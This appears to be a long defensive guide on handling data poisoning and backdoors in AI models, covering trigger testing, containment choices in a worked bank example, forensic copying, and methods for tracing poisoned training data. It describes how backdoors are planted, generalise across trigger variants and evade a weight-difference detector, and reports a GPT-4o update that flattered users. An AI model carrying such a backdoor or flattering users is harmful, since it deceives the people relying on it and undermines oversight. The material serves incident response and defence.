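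The team also has to run the same inputs without the trigger and with random text in its place. In one of the models that Hughes and colleagues tested, 97% of random strings made the model label a dangerous request as safe, so the real trigger's success did not show that the model had a backdoor. The team should also try variants of the trigger. A model the researchers had trained to respond to phrases about Joe Biden also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, with success rates of up to 97%. The first trigger a team finds may be only one example of a broader trigger, and an older version of the model might respond more strongly to a different example.

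With sixty versions, a binary search finds the first poisoned one in six tests, but only if every later version also has the backdoor. Training on clean data can slowly weaken a backdoor, so a later version may pass the test although an earlier one fails. Testing every version is slower but doesn't require the backdoor to persist.

Testing earlier versions of a model shows when the attack began to work, which may be well after the first poisoned data arrived. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, the backdoor appeared only after the model had seen enough poisoned documents; 100 were too few and 250 were enough. Suppose the same numbers apply to a company that trains a new model every month on all the data it has collected, and an attacker adds 50 poisoned documents to that data each month. The second model, trained on 100 of them, passes the test, and the fifth, trained on 250, fails. If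 the company restores the last version that passed and resumes training on newly collected data, the attacker may need only a few more documents, because that version has already learned from at least 100. The company has to examine the data itself to find out when the first poisoned documents arrived.

### When nobody knows the trigger

Often a team only suspects poisoning, because of a warning about a data source or a few strange outputs it can't reproduce. Testing stored versions in order doesn't work if the team doesn't know the trigger, because a clean version and a poisoned one can get the same scores on every test.

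The team can try to find the trigger. Hughes and colleagues inserted about 24,000 candidate tokens one at a time into some 150 prompts and ranked them by how often the model misbehaved. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. This takes about 3.6 million runs per model, which is feasible for a small one. However, the researchers had put the planted trigger on the candidate list. A responder who doesn't know the trigger could try every individual token in the vocabulary, but not every four-token phrase. Three automated search methods never found the planted trigger.

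Another approach is to compare the suspect model with an older one. Khilar's method takes the difference between the two sets of weights and measures how strongly it acts on each token in the vocabulary. It then looks for a token that stands out compared with several clean fine-tuned versions of the same base model. For the "Quartz ledger:" backdoor, the top result was "ledger". The method found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models. It failed when the attacker trained the model to keep that measurement low, and this training didn't weaken the backdoor. Khilar also makes no claims for models much above a billion parameters. Still, the method is a reason for organisations to keep clean versions that are too old to put back into service.

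Such comparisons depend on the older model being clean. If both models contain the backdoor, the difference between them may show little sign of it. *BackFlush* (2026) makes a similar criticism of POTS, a method that looks for unusual weight changes between successive checkpoints. When the poisoning happened early, POTS treats its effects as normal.

Attempts to find a general sign of backdoors in weight changes have had only moderate success. The method in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) scored 0.721 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of backdoored from clean models. Without reference examples of backdoor training, it scored 0.232, so it tended to rate clean models as more suspicious than backdoored ones.

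A team with only one version of a model could ask an AI system to inspect it. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) tested this with Opus 5.5, which could run each suspect model and examine its weights but had no access to other versions. It cleared 96 of 103 clean models, but also 47 of 114 backdoored ones. The researchers had created the backdoors by editing the weights directly, so the results may differ for models poisoned through their training data. If the error rate were similar, Opus 5.5 would clear about four in ten poisoned versions, which is too many for a team to put an old model back into service based on this inspection alone.

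## Containment when a business depends on the model

A team may need weeks to date a poisoning and find its trigger. Containment limits the damage in the meantime, while the bank's customers go on making payments. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) summarises advice from In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that works for US intelligence agencies. It recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before deployment, because it can take weeks to understand why a system went wrong.

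The plan has to work before anyone knows whether there has been an attack. In-Q-Tel and a partner analysed 169 publicly reported AI incidents from 1988 to 2021 and found that 95% involved no attacker. An ordinary fault is therefore often the more likely explanation when a model goes wrong, and a team that waits for proof of an attack before acting may be delayed for a long time.

Microsoft advises responders to stop the harm first and investigate in parallel. Its own teams try to reduce harm within the first hour by blocking known bad inputs and restricting access. They extend these measures over the next 24 hours and correct the model or its filters later. Speed matters because a gap in a safety filter can let through thousands of harmful outputs before a person sees the first one.

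### From pausing training to switching off

The mildest measure is to stop training on new data. An engineer at the bank could cancel the retraining due on 1 October in minutes, and customers wouldn't notice. The bank should still store the incoming payment records, but separately, because it will need the good ones later and the bad ones are evidence. Pausing keeps the next model from learning more false labels, but the September model stays in service with everything it has already learned. It also goes out of date, so a long pause lets through more new kinds of fraud.

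A filter against a known trigger takes minutes to set up and leaves the model running. Microsoft considers such block lists necessary in an emergency but "a losing proposition" as a permanent fix, because attackers adapt. The filter may also miss inputs that only resemble the trigger, and a backdoor may respond to these too, as Hughes and colleagues found with a model they trained to react to Joe Biden.

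A trained filter can catch more variants, but it takes longer to build and blocks more legitimate requests. In June 2026, Anthropic built one against a single known jailbreak of its Claude Fable 5 model. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, not a backdoor. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the filter was ready in under three weeks and blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless coding requests than before.

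If nobody knows the trigger, the team can't tell exactly what an input filter should block. It could block strings of rare characters, but the most effective trigger in Hu and colleagues' experiments was a file path that could appear in a genuine request. CoSAI also suggests lowering a language model's temperature, which makes its choice of words less random, but a backdoor that works nearly every time would probably still work.

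Output filters can work without a known trigger if the harmful output can be recognised on its own. The operator of a coding agent, for example, can block every command that downloads and runs a script, and accept that some legitimate commands will be blocked too. The bank can't do this, because a payment approved by mistake looks the same as any other approved payment.

Cutting a model's permissions limits the damage even when nobody can recognise the bad output. For agents, CoSAI recommends disabling tools and tightening authorisation, which a prepared team can do in minutes. The model can still do harm through any permission it keeps, or through a person who follows its advice. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) describes a power-grid operator who, short of time, accepts an unsafe but plausible recommendation from a compromised assistant. The paper favours giving such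 systems narrow permissions from the start, with human approval for important actions and a way to roll back.

If people review the risky cases, they can catch the model's most expensive mistakes. If the bank has 4,000 large payments a day and a reviewer can check 100, it needs 40 reviewers, who cost $25,000 a day at $625 each. Review can begin within hours if trained staff are on call, but hiring and training them could take weeks. Review fails if tired reviewers just agree with the model, or if the criminals keep their payments below the review limit.

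Rolling back to an earlier version removes the backdoor from service if that version is clean. This can take minutes for a small model on one server and a day for a very large service. The bank can't use rollback because all six of its stored versions are poisoned. Rollback also fails if the team restores a poisoned version that seems clean.

Switching to another model avoids the need for a clean older version, but the substitute must not share the suspect model's base or its poisoned training data. If the team has already tested the substitute on the same task, it can redirect requests within minutes. Otherwise the team finds the substitute's mistakes while customers are using it. Anthropic switches models for individual requests. When its filter blocks a request to Fable 5, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead.

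Switching off a model stops both its harmful and its useful work, often within seconds. The result depends on the fallback, which is the rules, people or other model that take over while it is off. If a bank's payment system approves every payment when the fraud model is off, switching it off would let through the fraud it was still catching. Switching off also doesn't reverse past decisions or stop copies of the model that other departments or partners run.

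### The bank's decision

By the evening of 15 September, the bank has blocked the one shop it knows about. But the criminals may own others that the model has also learned to trust. Let p be the probability that the model is poisoned in this way and that the criminals are exploiting it now. The bank compares three choices by their expected cost, in thousands of dollars a day:

- Running on costs 200p, because exploitation costs 200 a day if it is happening.
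- Switching off costs 70 whatever p is. The fallback is a set of simple rules that decline more genuine payments and miss more ordinary fraud.
- Manual review of large payments costs 25 + 40p. The 25 pays the reviewers, who stop 80% of the losses from exploitation and leave 40 of the 200.

Review costs less than leaving the model running when 25 + 40p is less than 200p, which is when p is above 25/160, or about 0.16. It also costs less than switching the model off at every value of p, because review costs at most 65, when the bank is certain of exploitation.

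Now suppose exploitation costs 500 a day and review still stops 80% of it. Leaving the model running costs 500p, and review costs 25 + 100p, so review is cheaper when p is above about 0.06. Switching the model off costs 70, which is cheaper than review when p is above 0.45.

| p | Run on, exploitation costs 200 | Review, exploitation costs 200 | Run on, exploitation costs 500 | Review, exploitation costs 500 | Switch off |
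|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 29 | 50 | 35 | 70 |
| 0.3 | 60 | 37 | 150 | 55 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 45 | 250 | 75 | 70 |
| 0.9 | 180 | 61 | 450 | 115 | 70 |

The bank doesn't need a precise value for p. If exploitation costs 200 a day, the bank should choose review whether p is 0.3 or 0.9. Estimating the possible losses is a better use of time, since a rise from 200 to 500 a day can change the best choice from review to switching the model off.

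The same calculation also shows the value of having reviewers ready. A bank without them can only keep the model running or switch it off, and at p = 0.35 either option costs 70 a day. Review would cost 39, so lacking reviewers costs the bank 31 a day until the investigation ends.

### What the sum leaves out

Criminals who notice that their large payments fail can split them into smaller ones. If review then stops only half of the losses, it costs 25 + 100p even when exploitation costs 200 a day, and switching the model off is again cheaper when p is above 0.45. The bank should keep measuring the share of fraud losses that review stops, and recalculate if it falls.

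The figures cover only the bank's own money. If the criminals also cost cardholders and other banks 300 a day, the total is 500 a day, and a bank that takes this harm seriously should use the higher figure. At p = 0.9, review would still be cheaper for the bank itself, although switching off would do less harm overall. Switching off also hurts other people, such as a traveller whose card stops working, and the bank should count that harm against it.

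An average daily cost is also a poor measure of irreversible harm. A hospital can't take back a wrong dose the way the bank can refund a stolen payment. When a single exploited error could kill someone, it may be right to switch the model off at a probability far below 0.45, provided the fallback is safer. The fallback isn't always safer. Thapa and colleagues point out that power, water and similar services have to run continuously and leave little time for testing, so an abrupt shutdown may itself be dangerous.

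### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

The best-documented rollback of a widely used model followed a faulty update, not an attack. In April 2025, OpenAI changed GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline:

| Date in April 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
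| Thursday 24 | OpenAI began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 | The release was complete |
| Sunday 27 | The problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions |
| Monday 28 | OpenAI began returning to the previous version |
| Tuesday 29 | The rollback finished after about 24 hours |

The new instructions quickly reduced much of the harm. The rollback took longer because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), free users had the old version back by Tuesday morning, and paying users were due to get it later that day.

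OpenAI's usual tests had missed the problem, and its release checks included no test for excessive flattery. Scores on its test sets generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. A new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably contributed to the problem. An attacker could supply the same kind of feedback dishonestly.

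OpenAI had advantages that the victim of a backdoor may lack. The symptom was visible in ordinary conversations, so the company didn't need a trigger to reproduce it. The start date was obvious, and OpenAI still had the previous version, with its more balanced answers, which it had replaced only days earlier. Changing the instructions helped because the unwanted behaviour was easy to describe. An instruction to ignore hidden triggers is much less specific, and nobody could tell from ordinary conversations whether it had worked.

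### Models withdrawn by government order

In 2026, two US government orders forced organisations to give up models at short notice. Both show how hard it can be to do without a model, although neither followed a discovery of poisoned data.

On 12 June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. The order gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), but Anthropic understood that the concern was a jailbreak. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users of both models and left its other models running. The government let some US organisations back onto Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order.

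Customers had had little time to become dependent on the models, but losing them still disrupted their work. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported that security teams had been using Mythos to find vulnerabilities and test their defences, and that more than a hundred technology and security executives asked the government to lift the ban. ServeTheHome's *Anthropic halts access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported that its writer had to stop a development project because the older Opus 4.7 and 4.8, though immediately available as fallbacks, were much less accurate at it.

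*Total Recall*, a commentary by the research and advisory firm Forrester, recommends testing fallback models before they are needed and listing every workflow that depends on one named model. It also suggests considering suppliers outside the United States. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, so an organisation that had planned to switch from one American company's newest model to another's might have found both restricted.

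The other withdrawal went much more slowly. On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, according to AP's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026). The company had refused to drop safeguards against mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Trump told agencies to "immediately cease" use but allowed a six-month phase-out. FedScoop found that the Commerce Department was using Claude for analytical reports, and a national laboratory was trying it for coding.

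CBS News reported that the Pentagon's work included removing Anthropic's products from systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. Contractors also had to stop using them on defence work. Hegseth's six-month deadline would have fallen on 27 August. In a memo of 6 March, Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, set a limit of 180 days, which moved the deadline to 2 September. A second memo, dated 2 April and obtained by Breaking Defense (2026), restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to 29 September.

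Davies also allowed exemptions for critical national security work "where no viable alternative exists", if the unit submitted a plan to reduce the risk. Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) describes these as exemptions for rare and extraordinary circumstances. They make sense when the alternative is to abandon essential work, but if the model had a backdoor, they would keep it running where it could do the most damage.

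Federal judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government-wide ban on Anthropic and the company's designation as a supply-chain risk were unlawful. According to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026), she noted that the government was discussing sensitive uses of Mythos, which didn't fit with a genuine fear that Anthropic would poison its own software. A week later, a senior Pentagon official maintained that the company was still designated a supply-chain risk, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026).

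The two orders took such different amounts of time to carry out partly because different organizations had to act. Anthropic could disable a model for everyone because customers' requests go through services that it or its cloud partners control. The Pentagon had to find every system and contractor that used Anthropic's products, then replace those products. A company that discovers a backdoor in a model it has built into dozens of products faces much the same task as the Pentagon, but doesn't have six months to complete it.

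### Who can switch the model off

An engineer who notices a model making strange approvals may know how to switch it off but not whether they are allowed to. In CoSAI's example division of roles, the incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, and a machine-learning engineer does it. The commander consults the legal staff and informs the communications staff. Microsoft says the commander doesn't need to be the deepest technical expert, as long as everyone knows who decides.

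CoSAI's example has no separate role for the manager of the service that depends on the model, although CoSAI tells organisations to adapt the roles to their needs. At the bank, the head of payments knows best what an hour without the model costs and should supply that estimate. But the head of payments also has a reason to favour keeping the model running, so probably shouldn't make the final decision.

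Agreeing on thresholds in advance avoids much of the argument. The bank could let the engineer on duty pause retraining at any time, and start manual review whenever the chance of exploitation seems higher than about one in six. Switching the model off could require approval from the incident commander, or from a named deputy if the commander can't be reached. Microsoft argues that escalating unnecessarily does little harm compared with escalating too late. That is true of a phone call or an evening of manual review, but less so of switching the model off, which costs the bank $70,000 a day even if the alarm is false.

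Brennen says a response policy should also cover the choice between watching an attacker (surveillance) and stopping them (interdiction). Watching for a few days might reveal more of the criminals' shops, but other people would lose money in the meantime. The bank can get some of the benefit without that harm by letting the model keep scoring payments while people or rules decide which ones to approve. Investigators can then see which payments the poisoned model would have approved. This works only until the criminals notice that their payments are failing and give up.

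### Copying the evidence before changing anything

CoSAI recommends making forensic copies, including copies of the model's weights, before containment. Many containment measures don't alter the evidence, though, so they don't have to wait for the copies. The bank can pause retraining and start manual review at once, then copy the model while the reviewers work. It needs the copy before it overwrites the model file, changes the filters or clears any stored data.

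Copying weights rarely takes long. A 13-billion-parameter model that takes up 26 gigabytes can be copied in about three and a half minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. The team should also save the standing instructions, chat template, filter settings and software versions, because the same weights can behave differently if any of these change. It should record each copy's hash, when it was made and who made it, so that others can later check that nobody has altered the copy. The law may restrict changes to a system under investigation.

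Training data and logs are larger and more likely to disappear. The team should immediately suspend every job that deletes old records or models. If the bank forgets, its system will delete April's model on 1 October. That model is poisoned, but it is the oldest one left, and comparing it with later versions could help investigators date the attack. Some containment steps also destroy evidence. For an assistant that remembers conversations, CoSAI suggests resetting the memory and purging the history, which may contain the only record of what the attacker typed.

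Logs need to contain the exact outputs as well as the inputs. CoSAI notes that a language model may answer the same request differently the next time, so investigators may not be able to reproduce a harmful answer. A fraud model normally gives the same score to the same input, but the input may include figures such as the number of payments in the previous hour. If the bank hasn't logged those figures, it may not be able to reconstruct the input. Microsoft warns that privacy settings often limit logging, and advises organisations to decide how much to log before an incident.

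A company that uses a supplier's model over the internet can't copy the weights, but it can save its own requests, the answers, the times and the exact model version. It should quickly ask the supplier to preserve the rest. Anthropic, for example, requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 to investigate jailbreaks, and a customer who asks after two months may find the records gone.

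## Tracing the poisoned training data

The bank's investigators start with one stolen-card payment that the model wrongly approved. An archive of, say, ten million labelled payments contains the few hundred false labels that caused the model to approve it. Tracing means working back from the payment to those labels, which the bank has to remove from the archive before it retrains the model.

Checking training items one at a time reveals little, because poisoned items work together. If 500 false labels trained the model to treat a shop as trustworthy, removing any one of them changes almost nothing. Testing every possible group is also infeasible, since even 100 items form more than 10³⁰ groups.

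Researchers judge a tracing method by its precision, the share of flagged items that are poisoned, and its recall, the share of all poisoned items that it flags. If 500 payments have false labels and a method flags 600 payments, including 450 of those 500, its precision is 75% and its recall is 90%.

### Discarding innocent groups

Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, start with the whole training set and keep discarding groups that had nothing to do with the bad output. Their method relies on gradients. A number called the loss measures a model's error on an item, and the item's gradient shows how that loss would change if each weight changed slightly. Items with similar gradients push the weights in similar directions during training. The procedure has four steps:

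1. Compute a gradient for each training item, showing how the weights would move if the model unlearned it.
2. Sort the items into two clusters with similar gradients.
3. Make a copy of the model forget one cluster. The researchers fine-tune the copy to give every class equal probability for the items in that cluster, while keeping its answers on all the others. Then they give the copy the input that caused the bad output.
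4. If the bad output is at least as strong as before, discard the cluster as innocent and split what remains. When no cluster can go, the remaining items are the suspected poison.

In one test, the trigger was a yellow square on small photos. The original model's average loss corresponded to about 91% confidence in the attacker's chosen class. Unlearning an innocent cluster of training data raised that confidence to about 98%, while unlearning the poisoned cluster lowered it to about 0.1%.

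Shan and colleagues tested the method on nine combinations of attack and dataset, with 1,000 bad outputs for each. Precision ranged from 98.4% to 99.8% and recall from 96.8% to 99.9%. The slowest trace, through 2.6 million photos of faces, took about three and a half hours on a machine with one graphics processor. The poisoned data the method missed also tended to have little effect. In a face-recognition attack triggered by eyeglasses, leaving out the missed images lowered the attack's success by 0.08%, compared with 1.02% for the same number of poisoned images chosen at random.

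The same procedure can help a team decide whether poisoning caused a mistake at all, which is useful because most AI incidents involve no attacker. An ordinary mistake depends on the training data as a whole, so making the model forget either cluster usually changes the mistake, and the method can't discard either one. In tests on ordinary mistakes and on inputs altered to fool a model with no poison in its training data, the method never attributed the error to poisoning.

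The standard backdoor tests were favourable to clustering in one respect, because 10% of the training data was poisoned. When an attacker plants a few hundred items among millions, the clustering has a far smaller share of poisoned data to detect.

### Scoring each item's influence

Another approach gives each training item a score for how much it contributed to the bad output. The standard estimate, called an influence function, approximates what would happen to the bad output's loss if the developer had left out one item and retrained:

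I(z, t) ≈ (1/n) ∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is the training item, t is the input together with the bad output, n is the number of training items, and ∇L(t) and ∇L(z) are the gradients of the loss on t and z. The formula multiplies the gradients together, so the score is high when training on z moves the weights in a direction that makes the bad output more likely. If the score is positive, removing z would raise the loss on the bad output and so make that output less likely.

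The Hessian, H, measures how sharply the average loss over all the training data curves as the weights change. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts a push on the weights into an estimate of how far they would move. Where the loss curves sharply, a single training item can barely shift the weights, because moving them would quickly raise the loss on the rest of the data.

Suppose a model has only two weights, the bad output's gradient is (1, 2), and a training item's gradient is (3, 1). Without the Hessian, their dot product is 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5, most of it from the first weight. If the loss curves ten times as sharply along the first weight, H⁻¹ might multiply that weight's term by 0.1 and leave the other unchanged. The result is then 0.3 + 2 = 2.3, most of it from the second weight.

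The Hessian has one entry for every pair of weights, so for a model with 125 million weights it would have nearly 16 quadrillion. Practical methods approximate it or leave it out. Even so, when Shan and colleagues tried influence functions on small photos, precision and recall were both below 69%. On a dataset of 1.28 million larger photos, the calculation hadn't finished after 15 days on four graphics processors.

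*Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) gives one reason influence functions are poor at finding poisoned data. Models often learn poisoned examples quickly and confidently, so the loss on those examples becomes tiny. A tiny loss usually comes with a tiny gradient, which makes the examples look unimportant. The paper demonstrates this with 10,000 photos of frogs and aeroplanes and 150 handwritten zeros labelled "airplane". The zeros taught the model to classify other zeros as aeroplanes, but influence functions gave the highest scores to photos of frogs.

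Renormalisation divides each gradient by its length so that only its direction counts. The most successful versions leave out the Hessian and add up how closely the gradients match at several training checkpoints. A team that kept only the finished model would lose much of this information.

Hammoudeh and Lowd remove the highest-scoring items, retrain, and repeat until the model answers the chosen input correctly. In a test on a language model with 125 million parameters, the training data contained 50 poisoned sentences and 67,349 clean ones. The method removed 99.6% of the poison and about 13 clean sentences (0.02%). It found only 65.1% of the poison when the attack used subtly altered photos with correct labels against an image classifier.

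The process always succeeds on the chosen input, because it continues until the model gets that input right. Other inputs with the trigger are a fairer test. Across all of them, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 4.7% for a speech recogniser and from 90.5% to 11.9% for an image classifier.

### Changing the bad output and scoring again

*Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) also starts from a single bad output, but measures how influence scores change when the image that produced it is altered. The method blurs, rotates or recolours the image and pairs it with a random label, which breaks its connection to the poison. The poisoned items' scores then drop consistently, while clean items' scores show no clear pattern. The method flags an item if its score drops far enough under nearly all the alterations.

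The researchers tested three attacks on each of two sets of small photos. After they retrained without the flagged items, every attack succeeded less than 5% of the time. The best competing methods got below 5% in three of the six cases. But precision ranged from 2.1% to 37.3%, and recall from 19.4% to 100%. In one case the method found all 125 poisoned images among 50,000, at a precision of 2.9%. It must therefore have flagged about 4,300 images.

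In the case with the lowest recall, the method found only about 97 of 500 poisoned images, yet retraining without the flagged items stopped the attack completely. Removing only the 400 or so poisoned images it had missed left the attack working every time. A short list can therefore be enough if it includes the items the attack depends on, but investigators can't tell whether it does from its length.

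Tracing is more precise when it starts from several bad outputs. In a test on larger photos, precision rose from 49.0% with one bad output to 66.7% with five, and barely changed between five and ten. Starting from a known poisoned training image was less reliable. On one dataset it found only 8.4% of the poison, and the attack still worked. An investigator who finds a suspicious training file should therefore still look for the outputs it may have caused.

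### Code completion and larger language models

Companies that fine-tune large language models rarely store the gradients from training. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) describes CodeTracer, which traces backdoored code suggestions without gradients, using only the fine-tuning files, the programmer's request and the bad suggestion.

A separate language model first writes a structured description of what is unsafe about the suggestion, including ways an attacker might disguise it. A search tool then compares the unsafe code with every function in the training files and selects the 500 most similar files. The language model checks each file for the same unsafe behaviour. Because the search compares individual functions, adding harmless functions to a file doesn't hide the harmful one.

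The researchers tested CodeTracer on eight attacks involving three kinds of vulnerable code. Each dataset had 80,000 clean files and 20 poisoned ones, or 140 for one attack. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files, took under 50 seconds and cost about $0.33 per bad suggestion. After the researchers removed the files it flagged, the attacks succeeded at most 3% of the time. Shan and colleagues' clustering method missed between 17% and 89% of the same poisoned files, because the poisoned code was too similar to the clean code to form a separate cluster.

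CodeTracer also flagged between 25 and 72 clean files in each test. Gao and colleagues report this as a false positive rate of about zero, which is fair for a dataset of 80,000. But when an attack used only 20 poisoned files, those made up about 22% to 44% of the flagged files. A person can read 60 files in a day, so the false positives are more a nuisance than a serious problem.

Searching for similar text relies on the poison resembling its effect. Fine-tuning a model on insecure code can also make it give harmful advice unrelated to programming, and a text search would be unlikely to connect that advice to the code. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) tested whether gradients could connect them. It scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 closely matched secure code examples by how well their gradients aligned with those of the harmful answers. A random insecure example outscored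 a random secure one 86.5% of the time in one model but only 60.4% in another, compared with 50% for guessing.

Reddy and colleagues' method is fast because it compresses the gradients, drops the Hessian and uses only the last four blocks of the network. It processed 939,343 fine-tuning examples in about an hour on eight high-end graphics processors. They also report that LoRIF, the method they simplified, has been used on models with up to 70 billion parameters. They studied data that weakens a model's safety, not a planted backdoor, so their speed results are better evidence for responders than their accuracy results.

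Gradient-based methods can also perform poorly on backdoors in small fine-tuning sets. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes a test with 5,000 examples, 5% of them poisoned with the trigger "TY". Gradient-based methods did poorly because the poisoned and clean examples were so similar. RepT, which uses the model's internal representations of the examples, achieved nearly 100% precision.

All these language-model tests traced fine-tuning data. Tracing pretraining data is harder because the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays nearly constant as the dataset grows, as Souly and colleagues found. If a dataset of 260 million documents contained 250 poisoned ones, scoring the whole dataset would take under 12 days at Reddy and colleagues' speed, with documents and a model of similar size. That looks feasible, but a method that wrongly flagged just 0.05% of clean documents would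 flag 130,000 of them, about 520 for every poisoned one, which looks like too many to check by hand.

### Following the source

A provenance record is a log of where each training item came from, when it arrived and which models used it. Once investigators confirm one poisoned item, they can look up its source and list everything else that source supplied. A database can do this in minutes, without computing gradients.

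Suppose the bank's record includes the account, shop and arrival date for every label. The investigators look up the shop that received the stolen-card payment and find 600 undisputed payments from 30 accounts. The earliest arrived on 1 February, so the bank can now date the attack, which it couldn't do by testing its stored models. The same 30 accounts made 900 other payments, and 250 of those went to a second shop with no other customers. The bank can block that shop too, and look for other accounts and shops connected to these.

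The remaining 650 payments went to supermarkets, petrol stations and similar businesses, and most are probably genuine. The bank can discard them all from an archive of ten million with little loss. A developer who found a poisoned Wikipedia article could hardly discard all of Wikipedia, and would need a more specific link, such as the editor's account or the time of the edit.

Shan and colleagues recommend combining provenance records with their method. The method traces a bad output back to an initial set of poisoned items, and the records link those items to an unreliable supplier or a breached server. But they describe data provenance for this purpose as an open problem, because the records have to be accurate and hard to tamper with. An intruder who can change the training data may also be able to change the records, so the bank should keep them on a separate system.

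In federated learning, the organisation running the model may be able to identify only the source of the poison. Phones, hospitals or banks train a shared model on their own data and send a central server only the resulting changes to the weights, so the server never sees the data. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) therefore traces an attack to the participants responsible. *UTrace* (2024) also addresses forensics for private collaborative learning. Gao and colleagues point out that such methods typically assume someone stored gradient information during training. If 1,000 participants each send 400 megabytes in each of 500 rounds, storing it all takes 200 terabytes. A participant identified this way would still have to search its own data for the poison.

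### What a responder has to work with

Most of these methods need a bad output to start from. The bank has one, but a company that has only been warned about a data source may not. Hammoudeh and Lowd offer a partial solution. They observed that an attacked input usually has an unusual number of highly influential training items, and their method ranks inputs by this measure. It was nearly perfect on three of their four attacks, and on the other it ranked the attacked input first about three times out of four. A company could run it on logged requests if at least one contained the trigger.

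The training data must also still exist in the form the model learned from. Hughes and colleagues warn that an attacker may have deleted the poisoned items before anyone investigates. No method can flag a deleted file, but a separate provenance record would at least show that something was missing. A company that downloaded a finished model has to ask the supplier to do the search.

Spreading the poison widely can defeat a search by source. If 250 poisoned comments sit on 250 websites under different names, the record for one doesn't lead to the others. Methods that compare gradients or content are more useful here because they don't depend on the source. Shan and colleagues tried to split an attack's poison into two clusters, but items with the same trigger and purpose stayed close together, and precision and recall remained at about 97% or higher in the face-recognition test. When they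 disguised the poison as clean data, precision was still 95.9%, and the attack's success rate fell from 99.5% to 28.3%. Nobody has shown that attackers would also have to weaken an attack on a large language model to hide it.

An attacker may also try to get an innocent supplier blamed. Shan et al. and Gao et al. both acknowledge that their methods are vulnerable to this, for instance through invented reports of bad outputs, and recommend that a person check the result. A team can safely quarantine a supplier's data based on a trace alone, but it should have other evidence before accusing the supplier.

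### How much confidence to place in the list

The best results come from very different conditions, as these examples show:

| Method | Poison in the training data | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discarding innocent groups | 10% of 1.28 million photos | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| Renormalised influence | 50 of about 67,400 sentences | 99.6% | about 79% |
| CodeTracer | 20 of 80,020 code files | about 99% | about 33% |
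| Δ-Influence | 125 of 50,000 photos | 100% | 2.9% |

Researchers can calculate recall because they planted the poison and know how much there is. Responders usually identify only some of the poisoned data, and because they don't know the total, they can't directly tell how much they missed. Retraining after removing only some of the poison can leave a backdoor working.

Precision is easier to estimate. If investigators check 100 random items from a list and find 60 poisoned, the precision is probably between 50% and 70%. Checking random items that aren't on the list is much less informative. If the bank checks 300 of them and finds nothing wrong, up to 1% of the rest could still have false labels, or about 100,000 items in an archive of ten million.

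Comparing the results of two search methods gives a rough estimate of how many false labels both missed. Suppose the bank's provenance search finds 850 false labels, and a search based on influence scores finds 600, of which 540 are also on the provenance list. The provenance search found 90% of the labels that the influence search found, which suggests that it caught about 90% of all the false labels. The total would then be about 944. Together the two searches found 910, so about 34 may be missing. The number missing could well be higher, because both methods may miss the same unusual items.

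The bank's report should therefore give the 910 confirmed labels separately from the 650 suspicious ones, and state which bad outputs and records the investigators started from. It should give 34 as a probable minimum, and name any period whose data no longer exists. If the 60 labels that only the influence search found belong to a third shop, the investigators should follow that shop's accounts before they give any total.

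## Retraining as eradication, its cost and its delay

The bank's investigators have listed 910 false labels, and the bank has blocked the shops behind them. But the September model still contains what it learned from those labels, and the bank has no clean version to replace it with. The thorough remedy is to retrain the model from a point before the poisoning, on data without the poison. This is the closest equivalent to wiping a disk and installing a fresh image of software that someone has already checked, except that a retrained model is only as clean as its new training data.

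### From starting point to handover

Where retraining should start depends on where the poison entered the model. If it came with the fine-tuning data, the team can go back to the base model and repeat only the later stages. If it came with the pretraining data, the team has to start again from random weights. A company that downloaded a poisoned base model can't retrain it without the supplier's data, so it has to build on a different one. The bank already trains its fraud model from scratch every month, so it needs only clean data.

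Checkpoints saved during the poisoned training run rarely help, because developers usually shuffle their data. If 250 poisoned documents sit at random positions in a run, the first one appears, on average, after about 0.4% (1/251) of the run, so restarting from the last checkpoint before it avoids almost no retraining. The exception is poison that arrived late, for example in a batch of new web pages that the developer added in a separate final stage.

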